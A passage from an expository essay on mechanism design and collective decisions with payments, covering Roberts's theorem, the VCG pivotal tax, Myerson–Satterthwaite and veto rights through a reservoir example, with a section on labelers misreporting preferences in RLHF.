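Even with payments, the choice of rules remains narrow. The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 what they must look like, and Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe his result as the counterpart of Gibbard–Satterthwaite for settings with money. Suppose there are at least three options, all attainable, that each person's value for each option can be any number, and that the rule is deterministic. If some set of payments makes the rule strategy-proof, it must choose an option $a$ that maximizes

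$$\sum_i \lambda_i v_i(a) - \kappa(a),$$

where $v_i(a)$ is person $i$'s value for the option. The weights $\lambda_i$ are fixed in advance, none of them is negative and at least one is positive. The term $\kappa(a)$ is a fixed handicap on each option. With equal weights of 1 and no handicaps, A wins by 60 to 55. If Ben's weight is 2, B wins by 85 to 70. If A carries a handicap of 10, B wins by 55 to 50. Giving all the weight to Ben makes him a dictator, so the rules that survive without money are still there, but they have company.

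Under a weighted sum, Dev has no veto, because a large enough gain to Ana outweighs any given loss to him unless her weight is zero. A rule that blocks any plan that would make someone worse off, or that caps the harm to any one person, is therefore not a weighted sum. With three or more options, no payments can make truthful reporting always best under such rules, at least if values have no limit. This weakens the fourth premise of the case for payment rules, that honest objections keep their force. If the steward wants a strategy-proof choice among several plans, it must be willing to override Dev's objection and can protect him only with money.

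Roberts's theorem depends on its assumption that values are unlimited. Mishra and Sen give an example, with two people and values between 0 and 1, of a strategy-proof rule that doesn't maximize a weighted sum. They also prove that a strategy-proof rule that treats all options alike must maximize a weighted sum even when values are limited. A steward that gives the status quo special protection doesn't treat options alike, so it may be able to use other rules when values are limited. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts's theorem beyond quasi-linear utility to one broader class of preferences, for rules that leave nobody worse off for taking part and pay no subsidies. These rules must still maximize a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay, again allowing for fixed handicaps.

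### Strategic feedback in AI training

The theorem also applies to a common way of training AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, labelers compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the system to produce what the labelers prefer. A labeler who wants the system to share their views can misreport which outputs they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They do not use payments, which they consider often impractical.

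In their model, each of $k$ labelers judges $n$ fixed pairs of outputs. A labeler's reward from an output is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ between labelers. A labeler may answer as though their weights were different from what they really are. The developer wants a policy, a rule for choosing outputs, that maximizes the labelers' average reward.

In one of the paper's examples, a labeler gains by feigning an objection. Two labelers each care about a different feature. Output *a* has half a unit of both features, while output *b* has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both answer honestly, *a* wins with a total of 1 to *b*'s 0.75, and the first labeler gets 0.5. If that labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, *a*'s reported total falls to 0.5 and *b* wins. The first labeler then gets 0.75 instead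 of 0.5, and the second gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can reduce the average reward under one existing method from near its maximum to almost zero.

Making the method strategy-proof can also make its results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategy-proof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy, however much data it has. The proof recasts elections as training problems in which every labeler values their favorite output at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. By Gibbard–Satterthwaite, a deterministic strategy-proof method must follow one labeler or confine itself to two outputs. If it follows a labeler whose second choice is everyone else's favorite, it picks an output with a total value of about 1 when another would give nearly $k$.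 If it is confined to two outputs, everyone may value both at almost nothing. Randomizing doesn't help, because the labelers may each have a different favorite but share a second choice. A lottery over single labelers never picks that shared choice, and a lottery over pairs of outputs rarely does if there are many outputs. With four labelers, the loss can reach three quarters of the attainable reward. This is a worst case, and labelers who mostly agree would lose far less.

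To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the system's behavior independently. Their algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each labeler's weights, which is the set of weights that makes their observed answers most probable, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins. If the weights were known exactly, only the sign of each median would matter, because the best policy pushes each feature up or down as far as it will go. With an odd number of labelers, one who wants more of a feature can sometimes raise its median by exaggerating how much, but can't turn a negative median positive, so the exaggeration gains them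 nothing.

In practice the weights are estimates, so a small incentive to lie remains. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, this incentive is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor that grows when a labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. With $k$ honest labelers, the shortfall from the best policy is of order $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, with a similar factor on the second term. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so for the shortfall to approach zero, $n$ has to grow faster than $k^2$.

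That guarantee also depends on the median weight approaching the average as labelers are added. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority, as in the original reservoir example. The median of 50, 30, 20 and −60 is 25, so a median rule would adopt the schedule, and would still adopt it if Dev's loss were 600. Dev gains nothing by exaggerating because the size of his loss does not affect the decision.

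## The pivotal tax: charging objectors for the cost they impose on others

Unlike a median rule, a *pivotal tax* lets the steward count every reported gain and loss in full. If someone's report changes the decision, the steward charges that person the net loss the change causes the others. The charge of 25 that deterred Ben from switching the choice from plan A to plan B was a tax of this kind.

### Where the idea came from

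In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson argued that no system of prices or questionnaires could get people to reveal what public goods were worth to them, because anyone could gain by lying. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, write that his argument discouraged many economists from looking for such a system.

William Vickrey found the key idea in 1961 while studying how a public marketing agency could learn the true supply and demand for a commodity. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, he considered paying each trader the net benefit that their report brought to everyone else. He saw that the agency would run at a loss, and turned to auctions. In the sealed-bid auction he proposed, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to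 the bidder who would otherwise have won.

Edward Clarke applied a similar idea to public goods in 1971. He started from a problem much like the steward's. People bargaining over something they must all share need unanimous agreement, and reaching it takes overwhelming effort in a large group. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* calls this a "unanimity transactions cost trap". Clarke proposed that society, perhaps through a court, assign everyone a share of the cost in advance. A person whose report increases the quantity then pays, for each extra unit, the part of its cost that the others' reported benefits don't cover.

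In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) came to the idea from the management of large firms. The head of a conglomerate divides resources among its units using messages from their managers, who may gain by lying. If the head pays each manager the other units' expected profit, minus a fixed charge, each manager wants whatever is best for the whole firm. The head doesn't need to know how accurate the messages are.

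In *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, Tideman and Tullock (1976) combined these ideas and named the charge the Clarke tax. They thought economists had overlooked Clarke partly because his idea was counterintuitive and partly because his writing was difficult. The mechanism is now usually called VCG, for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

### The rule at the reservoir

The steward would add two steps to the simple adding-up rule:

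1. Each user reports a value, and the steward adopts the schedule if the total is above zero, as before.
2. For each user in turn, the steward leaves out that user's report and adds up the others. If the decision stays the same, the user pays nothing. If it changes, the user is *pivotal* and pays the size of the others' total.
3. The steward sends the money outside the group, since users who expected a share of it might misreport to increase it.

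If everyone is truthful, the total is 40 and the steward adopts the schedule. Only Ana is pivotal, because without her report the total would be −10. She pays 10.

| User | Reported value | Others' total | Decision without this user | Tax | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | −10 | Status quo | 10 | +40 |
| Ben | +30 | +10 | New schedule | 0 | +30 |
| Chloe | +20 | +20 | New schedule | 0 | +20 |
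| Dev | −60 | +100 | New schedule | 0 | −60 |

Dev loses 60 and receives nothing. Suppose he reports a loss of 120 instead. The total falls to −20 and the old schedule continues, but the other three would have gained 100, so Dev pays 100 to avoid a loss of 60. He ends up 40 worse off than if he had told the truth.

Ben does no better with a false objection. If he reports −30 instead of +30, the total is again −20. Without his report it would have been +10, so he pays 10 and also loses the 30 he would have gained. Chloe's earlier scheme of claiming harm and asking for 10 to drop her objection earns her nothing, because the steward never pays anyone.

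Some lies cost the liar nothing, however. If Dev reports a loss of 90, the total is 10, the schedule still goes ahead, and he loses 60 as before. But Ana, Ben and Chloe are now all pivotal and pay 40, 20 and 10, so their combined tax rises from 10 to 70. A strategy-proof rule ensures that a lie never benefits the liar, but the lie may still harm other people.

### Why the truth is always best

The price a user pays to change the outcome depends only on $R$, the total that the others report, so the user can't bargain over it. If $R$ is positive, the schedule goes ahead unless this user's report stops it, which costs them $R$. Stopping it is worthwhile only if their loss is greater than $R$, and a truthful report stops it in exactly those cases. If $R$ is zero or negative, the status quo continues unless this user's report tips the total above zero, which costs them $-R$. That is worthwhile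 only if their gain is greater than $-R$, and a truthful report again tips the total in exactly those cases.

The argument extends to any number of options. Let $r_j(a)$ be the value that person $j$ reports for option $a$, and let $a^*$ be the option with the highest reported total. Person $i$ receives

$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a^*) \;-\; \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a).$$

The first term is the others' total for the option chosen. The second is the highest total they could have had if person $i$ had reported nothing. The difference is never positive, so it is a tax or zero. Adding person $i$'s true value for the chosen option gives their welfare:

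$$u_i = v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a^*) \;-\; \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a).$$

Person $i$ can't affect the last term, so they want the option that maximizes the sum of the first two. The steward picks the option that maximizes $r_i(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a)$. If person $i$ reports $r_i = v_i$, the two sums are the same, so the steward picks the option that person $i$ wants. The proof doesn't require the others to be truthful, or person $i$ to know anything about them.

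The proof still works if the last term is replaced by any other amount that person $i$'s report can't affect. This gives the family of *Groves mechanisms*. The simplest member drops the last term, so each person receives the others' reported total. At the reservoir, Ana would pay 10, Ben would receive 10, Chloe 20 and Dev 100. All four would end up with a welfare of 40, the group's total gain, so each would want that total to be as large as possible. But the steward would have to supply the net 120 paid out.

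Clarke's version avoids this expense. Tideman and Plassmann note that, in a choice between two policies, the tax also never exceeds the value the payer reported, so a truthful person never pays more than changing the decision is worth to them.

In a large group, few people are pivotal. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all Americans used such a process to set the federal budget, the taxes would come to about $2,000 in total, or a thousandth of a penny each. Reporting truthfully would still be each person's best choice, but people would have almost no reason to vote or to work out what they wanted. With four users and large stakes, the incentive is much stronger.

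### Choosing among three options

Tideman and Tullock illustrate the general rule with three voters and three options:

| Voter | Option A | Option B | Option C | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | |

Majority voting would produce no overall winner here, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A wins when the values are added up. Without voter 1, C would win with 70 to A's 40, so voter 1 pays the difference, 30. Without voter 3, B would win with 80 to A's 50, so voter 3 also pays 30. Voter 2 doesn't change the outcome and pays nothing.

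Voter 3 prefers C to A and could make C win by exaggerating. But the rule in effect sets a price on each option for each voter. For voter 3, B is free because it would win anyway, A costs 30, and C costs 60, since the other two voters value B at 80 and C at 20. C is worth 50 to voter 3, so making it win would leave voter 3 with a loss of 10, while A leaves a gain of 10.

Understating doesn't help either. If voter 1 reported that A was worth only 25, the totals would be 65 for A, 80 for B and 70 for C, so B would win. (Tideman and Tullock mistakenly write that C would.) Voter 1 would pay 10 for an option worth 20, for a net gain of 10, compared with 20 for telling the truth.

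The rule also assumes that the amount a voter would pay for a change doesn't depend on how much they have already spent. But a voter might pay 22 to get B instead of C, and 32 to get A instead of B, but only 50 to get A instead of C, because after spending 22 they would be poorer and more careful with the rest. A single list of values can't express this, since it would make the last figure 54. If voters reported a separate figure for each pair of options, the circles could return, so Tideman and Tullock prefer to have voters approximate with a single list. Assuming quasi-linear utility removes the problem, and this is reasonable when the sums are small compared with people's wealth.

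### Why other payments don't work

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves mechanisms always choose the decision that maximizes total value and always make truth the best report. A steward that dislikes these taxes therefore can't find a gentler set of payments with the same effect.

A case with one proposal shows why the charge for blocking must equal the value that others would lose. Suppose the others report that the schedule is worth a total of 100 to them. Dev's payment can't vary among reports that lead to the same decision, or he would choose whichever report paid best. So there can be only two payments, one if the schedule goes ahead and one if he blocks it. To maximize total value, the steward must adopt the schedule if Dev would lose 99 from it and drop it if he would lose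 101. Blocking must therefore cost Dev at least 99 more than letting the schedule go ahead, or he would block when he shouldn't, and at most 101 more, or he wouldn't block when he should. Repeating the argument with losses ever closer to 100, such as 99.9 and 100.1, shows that the difference must be exactly 100. The steward may add the same sum to both payments, since this leaves the difference unchanged.

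Laffont and Green's proof covered people with almost any values. A steward usually knows more, for example that nobody at the reservoir could lose more than 200. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that such knowledge rarely adds alternatives to Groves mechanisms. They remain the only option as long as the possible valuations are *smoothly connected*, meaning that any valuation can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. An unbroken range of possible losses meets this condition. Holmström called his result negative because Groves payments have undesirable features, notably that they need not sum to zero, and narrowing the possible valuations usually doesn't avoid them.

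The steward does have some freedom in setting the price when there are gaps between the possible losses. If the steward knew that Dev's loss was either 60 or 150, any blocking price between the two would lead to the right decision and keep him truthful. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a generalization of Groves mechanisms to find which payments raise the most money in such cases. But a steward would seldom have reason to rule out every loss between 60 and 150.

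The steward can also escape by not always maximizing total value. Athanasiou and Valletta's fixed-price rules, for example, preserve everyone's veto but miss some worthwhile schedules.

### When people can't state their values

The rule requires Dev to put a number on his loss, but he might find it much easier to say which of two schedules he prefers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) applies VCG to values learned from such comparisons, like those labelers make in AI training. In its main example, an electricity grid operator needs households to reduce or shift their heating by a fixed total amount, and wants to divide this burden with the least total discomfort. The households, however, can't say what their discomfort is worth in money.

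The operator first asks each household to choose between the options in $K$ pairs, selected so that the answers will be most informative. It assumes that a household's cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the adjustment in each room, and that a household picks the better of two options more reliably the more they differ. The operator uses each household's answers to estimate that household's weights. It then uses the estimated costs to choose an allocation, and pays each household what its participation saves the others.

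Under this method, a household may still gain a little by lying, but Landolt and colleagues prove a limit on how much. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from any pattern of false answers, whatever the other households answer, is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

ignoring some slowly growing factors. The payments make each household want the lowest total of its own true cost and the others' estimated costs. If the operator knew the household's true cost, honesty would achieve this exactly. A lie can therefore help only to the extent that the operator would have misjudged an honest household. At the reservoir, if the steward's questions determined each honest user's value to within 5, nobody could gain more than 5 by lying. Halving that limit would take about four times as many questions.

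Payments also avoid the large worst-case losses that Kleine Buening and colleagues found in strategy-proof methods without payments. If everyone is honest, the shortfall from the best decision in Landolt and colleagues' method goes to zero as the number of questions grows.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, Landolt and colleagues had one household overstate or understate its costs in its answers. When the operator paid households their estimated costs, overstating raised the household's welfare by as much as 0.22 in the simulation's units. Under VCG, none of the lies they tried gained more than 0.03. They also analyze a version in which the operator alternates between asking questions and allocating the burden. Over $T$ rounds, a household's maximum total gain from lying grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the average gain per round shrinks toward zero.

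These guarantees depend on the model of how people answer. Someone who chooses very consistently looks the same as someone with a lot at stake. Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator knows how consistent each household is. If it doesn't, they suggest that it could find out by offering the same option with different payments. They also assume that costs don't change over time.

The method also nearly guarantees voluntary participation, since an honest household can lose only about as much as the error in the operator's estimates. But this requires that the operator can leave a household out and get the reductions elsewhere. The steward can't leave Dev out, because a new schedule applies to everyone who uses the reservoir.

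### What happens to the veto

Dev can still block the new schedule under the pivotal tax, but doing so now costs him 100. Tideman and Tullock write that each person under their process has an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". Dev is entitled, free of charge, only to the outcome that would occur if he said nothing, which here is the new schedule. The old schedule has no special status, so he must pay to keep it. Ana can likewise pay 10 to bring about the new schedule, which costs Dev 60.

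Dev has to pay even when the group is better off with the old schedule. If he would lose 120, the new schedule would make the four worse off by 20 in total. His honest report stops it, but he still pays 100, the amount the others would have gained. In general, if Dev would lose $L$ and the others would gain $G$ on balance, he ends up worse off by the smaller of the two. He bears the loss if $L$ is smaller and pays $G$ to avoid it if $G$ is smaller. With a veto, he could block the change and lose nothing.

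Whoever makes the proposals can also make the objector pay repeatedly. Suppose the steward proposes three different schedules, one after another, each of which would cost Dev 60 and bring the others 40. Dev stops all three with honest reports and pays 40 each time, or 120 in total, to keep what he had at the start. If the steward put all three to the users at once, Dev would pay only 40. A steward could make Dev pay repeatedly without ill intent, by continuing to look for improvements.

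Tideman and Tullock raise a sharper version of the objection themselves. Suppose someone proposes to tear down one person's house and turn the site into a park. If the others report that the park is worth more to them than the house is to its occupant, the occupant loses the house and gets nothing. Tideman and Tullock accept that their process would allow this, but reply that majority rule allows it too. They add that people who adopted the process would want constitutional limits on what anyone could propose. For example, a proposal to take someone's property might be allowed only if it included reasonable compensation.

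The comparison with majority rule is fair, but it is little comfort to Dev, who is giving up a veto rather than a vote. Constitutional limits could protect him. A ban on schedules that flood a user's home, for instance, wouldn't depend on anyone's report, so nobody could gain from it by exaggerating. But Dev's protection would then come from the limits rather than the tax. A ban on flooding homes also wouldn't protect his crops, so someone would have to decide in advance which losses are serious enough to rule out a proposal and what compensation is reasonable.

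The pivotal tax therefore satisfies the second and third premises of the case for payment rules, at least for people who act alone and care only about this decision and its payments. They gain nothing by feigning or exaggerating an objection, and the steward never has to judge anyone's sincerity. The tax fails the fourth premise, that an honest objection protects Dev as much as his veto did. His 60 counts fully toward the total, but if the others outweigh it, he bears the whole loss. Paying him the 60 he reports would cover that loss, but Tideman and Tullock rejected such compensation because a voter who expected to lose would then report a larger loss.

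## Paying objectors for their reported losses, and what a veto right costs

Paying objectors the losses they report would protect Dev but also invite exaggeration, as Tideman and Tullock warned. Suppose the steward adopts the schedule whenever the reports add up to more than zero, then pays each objector their reported loss. If everyone is honest, Dev receives 60 and breaks even.

But the others report gains of 100, so if Dev reports a loss of 99, the total is still +1, the schedule goes ahead and he collects 99, a profit of 39. Ben can also profit by feigning an objection. If he reports −5 instead of +30 while the others are honest, the total is +5, so the schedule goes ahead and he gets his gain of 30 plus a payment of 5. But if Dev and Ben both tell these lies, the total is −34, so the schedule fails and everyone loses the chance to gain from it.

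Those who pay the compensation, by contrast, are tempted to understate their gains. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe cover Dev's 60 in proportion to the gains they report. Ben owes 18 if he reports his true gain of 30, but only about 8 if he reports 11. Schäfer (2017), in *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem While Preserving Property Rights*, describes similar misreporting in political reforms, debt restructuring and buying up land from many owners. Those who must be compensated exaggerate their costs, and the deal may collapse.

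### A truthful version that respects the veto

The simplest Groves mechanism pays each person the others' reported total if the steward acts, and nothing if it doesn't. This removes both temptations. At the reservoir, it leaves each of the four users with a net gain of 40.

This version also gives people as much protection as a veto. An honest person's welfare is their own value plus the others' reported total, and the steward acts only when that sum is positive, so an honest person can't end up worse off than under the status quo, whatever the others report. The second, third and fourth premises of the case for payment rules all hold: nobody gains by lying, the steward judges nobody's sincerity, and Dev's honest objection fully protects him. However, the steward has a shortfall of 120.

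The shortfall follows a simple formula. Each person's report counts toward the payments of the other $n-1$ people, so if the reports add up to a total gain of $S$, the payments add up to

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} r_j = (n-1)\,S .$$

With four users and a gain of 40, adopting the schedule costs 3 × 40 = 120, and this cost rises with the gain.

The steward can't find a cheaper strategy-proof scheme that makes the same decisions unless it knows something about people's possible losses. Laffont and Green showed that any such scheme must be a Groves mechanism, so the steward can only charge each person a fee that doesn't depend on their own report. Suppose it charges Dev such a fee when the others report 100. If his loss were 100 or more, the steward would keep the old schedule, and the fee would leave Dev worse off. Voluntary participation forbids this, and the fee can't vary with his loss, so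 it must be zero. The shortfall is therefore at least $(n-1)S$ if, whatever the others report, each person could have a loss large enough to make the new schedule not worth adopting.

The steward can reduce its shortfall if it knows more about the possible losses. If it knows that nobody can lose more than 60, it can charge Dev a fee of 40, because without the fee he would end up at least 40 ahead even with the largest possible loss. That leaves a shortfall of 80. If the steward also knows that Ana, Ben and Chloe can't lose at all, it can stop paying Ben and Chloe. Ana then pays 10, Dev receives 60, and the steward is still 50 short. It can't charge Ana more than 10 of the 50 she gains, because she could report a gain of just over 10 and still get the schedule.

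### Why two people can't always reach a deal

Strategy-proofness is a demanding standard, so the steward might accept a mechanism in which telling the truth is best only on average and the budget balances only on average. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even relaxing both requirements this way doesn't solve the problem for two people.

Suppose only Ana and Dev use the reservoir. Ana would gain from the new schedule and Dev would lose, but each knows only the size of their own gain or loss. The two amounts are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so Ana's gain may or may not exceed Dev's loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can then simultaneously make truthful reporting best on average, leave each person at least as well off on average as under the status quo, work without outside money, and adopt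 the schedule exactly when Ana's gain exceeds Dev's loss.

Suppose Ana's gain and Dev's loss are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Under the Groves payments, Ana pays Dev's reported loss and Dev receives Ana's reported gain. If she gains 80 and he loses 60, she pays 60, he receives 80, and the steward must supply the difference of 20, which is the entire net gain from the schedule. Across all possible cases, the steward supplies an average of 16.7.

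No mechanism that always makes the right decision can cost less on average than the Groves payments. If Ana's gain is 80, she can pretend that it is 79, so the mechanism must leave her better off than someone whose gain really is 79. How much better off depends only on how likely the schedule is to go ahead after each report. Adding up these differences from a gain of zero gives Ana's expected welfare at every possible gain, once her expected welfare at zero is known. That starting amount can't be negative, because participation is voluntary, and the Groves payments already set it at zero, so no such mechanism can leave her with less on average. The same argument applies to Dev, starting from a loss of 100.

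A self-financing mechanism has to give up some worthwhile schedules. One of the best in this example is an auction in which Ana makes an offer, Dev names a price, and they settle on the midpoint if her offer is at least as high as his price. In equilibrium, Ana understates her gain and Dev exaggerates his loss. If her gain is 80 and his loss is 60, she offers about 62 and he asks for 65, so they miss a deal worth 20. They agree only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least 25, and on average they capture 84% of the possible gains. People can be more honest than the theory assumes. In experiments with this auction that Schäfer reviews, strangers captured about 80% of the available gains without talking first, but 94% after talking face to face.

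The theorem also applies to ordinary haggling, because a mechanism that asks for reports can reproduce the outcome of any bargaining procedure by carrying out the strategy each person would have used. Figueroa (2026) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that if no mechanism can meet a set of requirements, no negotiation can either, however many rounds it has. This limits the Coase theorem, the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start, provided that nothing makes bargaining costly. Segal and Whinston (2016) treat private information as one of those costs.

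### Why larger groups do worse

When each person can veto a project, adding people makes the outcome less efficient, whereas in many markets adding participants brings it closer to efficiency. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) studies a profit-seeking firm that wants to build a polluting plant in a town. Each resident privately knows how much the pollution would hurt them, and each can veto the plant. The firm offers a scheme that uses the residents' claims to determine whether it builds and how much compensation it pays. Without private information, the firm would build whenever the plant was worthwhile, as Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018) note in a related model.

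Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that everyone must approve and that each person may value positively or negatively. They made no assumption about who designs the mechanism or why. They proved that as the group grows, the probability of an efficient "yes" falls to zero under every mechanism that meets the requirements. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, lists the conditions behind both papers' results: people's values are private and independent, participation is voluntary, the budget balances, nobody can be excluded from the project, and costs keep pace with the size of the group.

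In a numerical version of Rob's problem, suppose a plant would earn 60 for each of the town's $n$ residents, and each resident's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The average loss is 50, so in a large town the plant would almost certainly produce a net gain of about 10 per resident.

The firm must pay much more than the losses, however. If it pays more to someone who reports a loss of 50, it must also pay more to everyone with a smaller loss, because they could report 50 too. When truth is best on average, the expected payment for a loss $c$ works out to at least the *virtual cost*, $c + F(c)/f(c)$. Here $F(c)$ is the probability that a resident's loss is below $c$, and $f(c)$ is the probability density at $c$. In this example the virtual cost is simply $2c$. Writing $x = 1$ if the firm builds and $x = 0$ if not, the budget can balance on average only if

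$$E\left[\left(60n - \sum_i 2c_i\right)x\right] \ge 0 .$$

In a large town, the losses almost always average close to 50, so the firm would have to pay about 100 per resident from earnings of 60. To balance its budget, it can build only when losses average about 30 or less, which is rare. The table gives the chance that the plant is worth building and the chance that the firm builds it under the best mechanism that satisfies the condition.

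| Residents | Plant is worth building | Firm builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 75% | 21% |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | less than one in 100 billion |

With a single resident there is no conflict, since the firm's earnings are known and it can offer 60. Conflict starts with the second resident, because each report has less effect on the outcome in a larger group. Suppose the firm built whenever the reported losses were below its earnings. In a town of two, a resident who would lose 50 and claims 100 lowers the chance of a deal from 70% to 20%, which is a serious risk to take for extra compensation. In a town of 100, the same lie lowers the chance by only about a fiftieth of a percentage point. The resident could still gain up to 50 by lying, so the firm would have to pay nearly everyone as though their loss were 100. Neeman (1999), in *Property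 Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that the problem also arises in reverse. If the firm has a right to pollute and the residents must pay it to stop, each understates their loss so that the others will pay.

Everyone in the town of 100 can be more than 99.9% sure that the plant would do more good than harm, and it still almost never gets built. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which it is common knowledge that acting is efficient, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The probability of a "yes" still falls to zero. In the plant example, agreement would be certain only if the firm could afford to pay every resident 100, the largest loss anyone might have.

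### How much a group can raise

The result depends on costs growing with the group. In *Strength in Numbers*, Xi and Xie (2021) found that for projects that cost money but that nobody dislikes, the most a truthful, voluntary scheme can collect grows only with the square root of the number of people. A person will pay extra only to the extent that their report might decide the outcome, and the chance that it does is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a group of $n$. A hundred times as many people can therefore raise only about ten times as much. The chance of going ahead falls to zero if the cost grows faster than the square root of $n$, but Xi and Xie's mechanisms come close to full efficiency if it grows more slowly.

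If Dev were the only person harmed and the steward knew that he would lose 60, thousands of users who stood to gain could cover his loss. But if one user in four might be harmed, the compensation would grow in proportion to the size of the group, and the contributions would fall increasingly short of it.

These results assume that people share correct beliefs about how likely different values are. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption, for a cautious firm that wants to maximize profit and must use a strategy-proof, voluntary mechanism. Suppose a project costs half a unit per person, and each person values it at either 1 or 0. If 90 out of 100 people value it at 1, the project would bring a gain of 40. None of the 90 is pivotal under the efficient rule, so the firm can't charge any of them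 more than it could charge someone who values the project at 0. To raise money, the firm departs from the efficient rule and carries out this project with a probability below 0.1%. A designer with aims other than profit might do better.

### When neighbors' losses are related

The theorems of Rob and of Mailath and Postlewaite assume that people's values are independent of one another. This is implausible at a reservoir, because a dry summer hurts every farm. If losses are correlated, the steward can use the others' reports to check each person's claim.

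*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives an example in which a project costs 0.75 and two people each value it at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If the values are independent, no voluntary, self-financing mechanism can always make the right decision. If each person instead believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other has the same value, a suitable Groves mechanism would, on average, leave someone with a value of 1 ahead by 2/3 and someone with a value of 0 behind by 1/6.

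The designer can fix this by adding a bet on the other person's report. Each person receives 1 if the other reports 0, and pays 1.5 if the other reports 1. Someone with a low value thinks a report of 0 is more likely and expects to gain 1/6 from the bet. Someone with a high value expects to lose 2/3. With either value, a person now expects to break even overall and is willing to take part. People can't affect their own bets, so they still have no reason to lie. The designer keeps the entire gain from the project and no longer needs a subsidy.

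Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, applied this idea to polluting plants. The bets can become enormous when the correlation is weak, so he required that residents never have to pay. He proved that even under this requirement, with enough residents, a mechanism can approve the plant whenever it is worthwhile and balance the budget on average. A weak correlation is enough, provided that for every possible level of loss there is some chance that nearly everyone shares it.

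Pesendorfer's formula, however, can pay harmed residents only when the plant isn't built. Suppose there are 100 residents who each lose either 1 or nothing, the number harmed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the plant earns 0.6 per resident. The formula pays each harmed resident about 18 times their loss, but only if all 100 residents report harm. A harmed resident thinks this has about a 2% chance of happening, while an unharmed one thinks it much less likely and so has little reason to lie. But if all 100 are harmed, the plant isn't worth building, so the firm never builds when it pays. Harmed residents break even on average before they know what the others will report, but Dev would get nothing if the plant were built. For mechanisms whose budget balances every time, Pesendorfer proved only that the chance of approval stays above zero in large towns.

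Correlation also helps only if people's beliefs reveal their values. Suppose Chloe's field is on high ground. Like Dev, she expects a dry summer to ruin her neighbors, but she would lose nothing herself. The steward can't use bets on the neighbors' reports to distinguish her from Dev, because both expect the same reports. Neeman shows that once such people are possible, the probability of a "yes" again falls to zero as the group grows, even if values are highly correlated. The steward would also need to know the correlations precisely, and the neighbors would have an obvious reason to coordinate their reports.

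### Weakening the veto

The group could instead give up part of the veto. Neeman considered a plant that can run at any level from 0 to full capacity. The firm may run it up to a fixed level without asking, and any resident may refuse permission to go higher. Residents have a reason to understate their losses if they might have to pay for less pollution, and to overstate them if they might be paid to accept more. If the level is well chosen, these incentives can balance closely enough for voluntary bargaining to reach the efficient outcome. Usually a range of levels works, so lawmakers needn't find an exact figure. In other cases no level works and an arbitrator has to impose the outcome, but little coercion is needed if the level is well chosen.

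At the reservoir, the steward might be allowed to change releases by up to a third without consent, while any user could block larger changes. Dev would then bear the first third without compensation.

Majority rule removes the individual veto, but the minority can lose heavily. Dearden explains that in very large groups, the minority has to give up as much in total as an outside sponsor would otherwise have to contribute. In the plant example, a sponsor would have to add 40 per resident for everyone to receive 100. Under majority rule, the losing side would bear that amount for a gain of only 10 per resident.

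### Who could pay the shortfall

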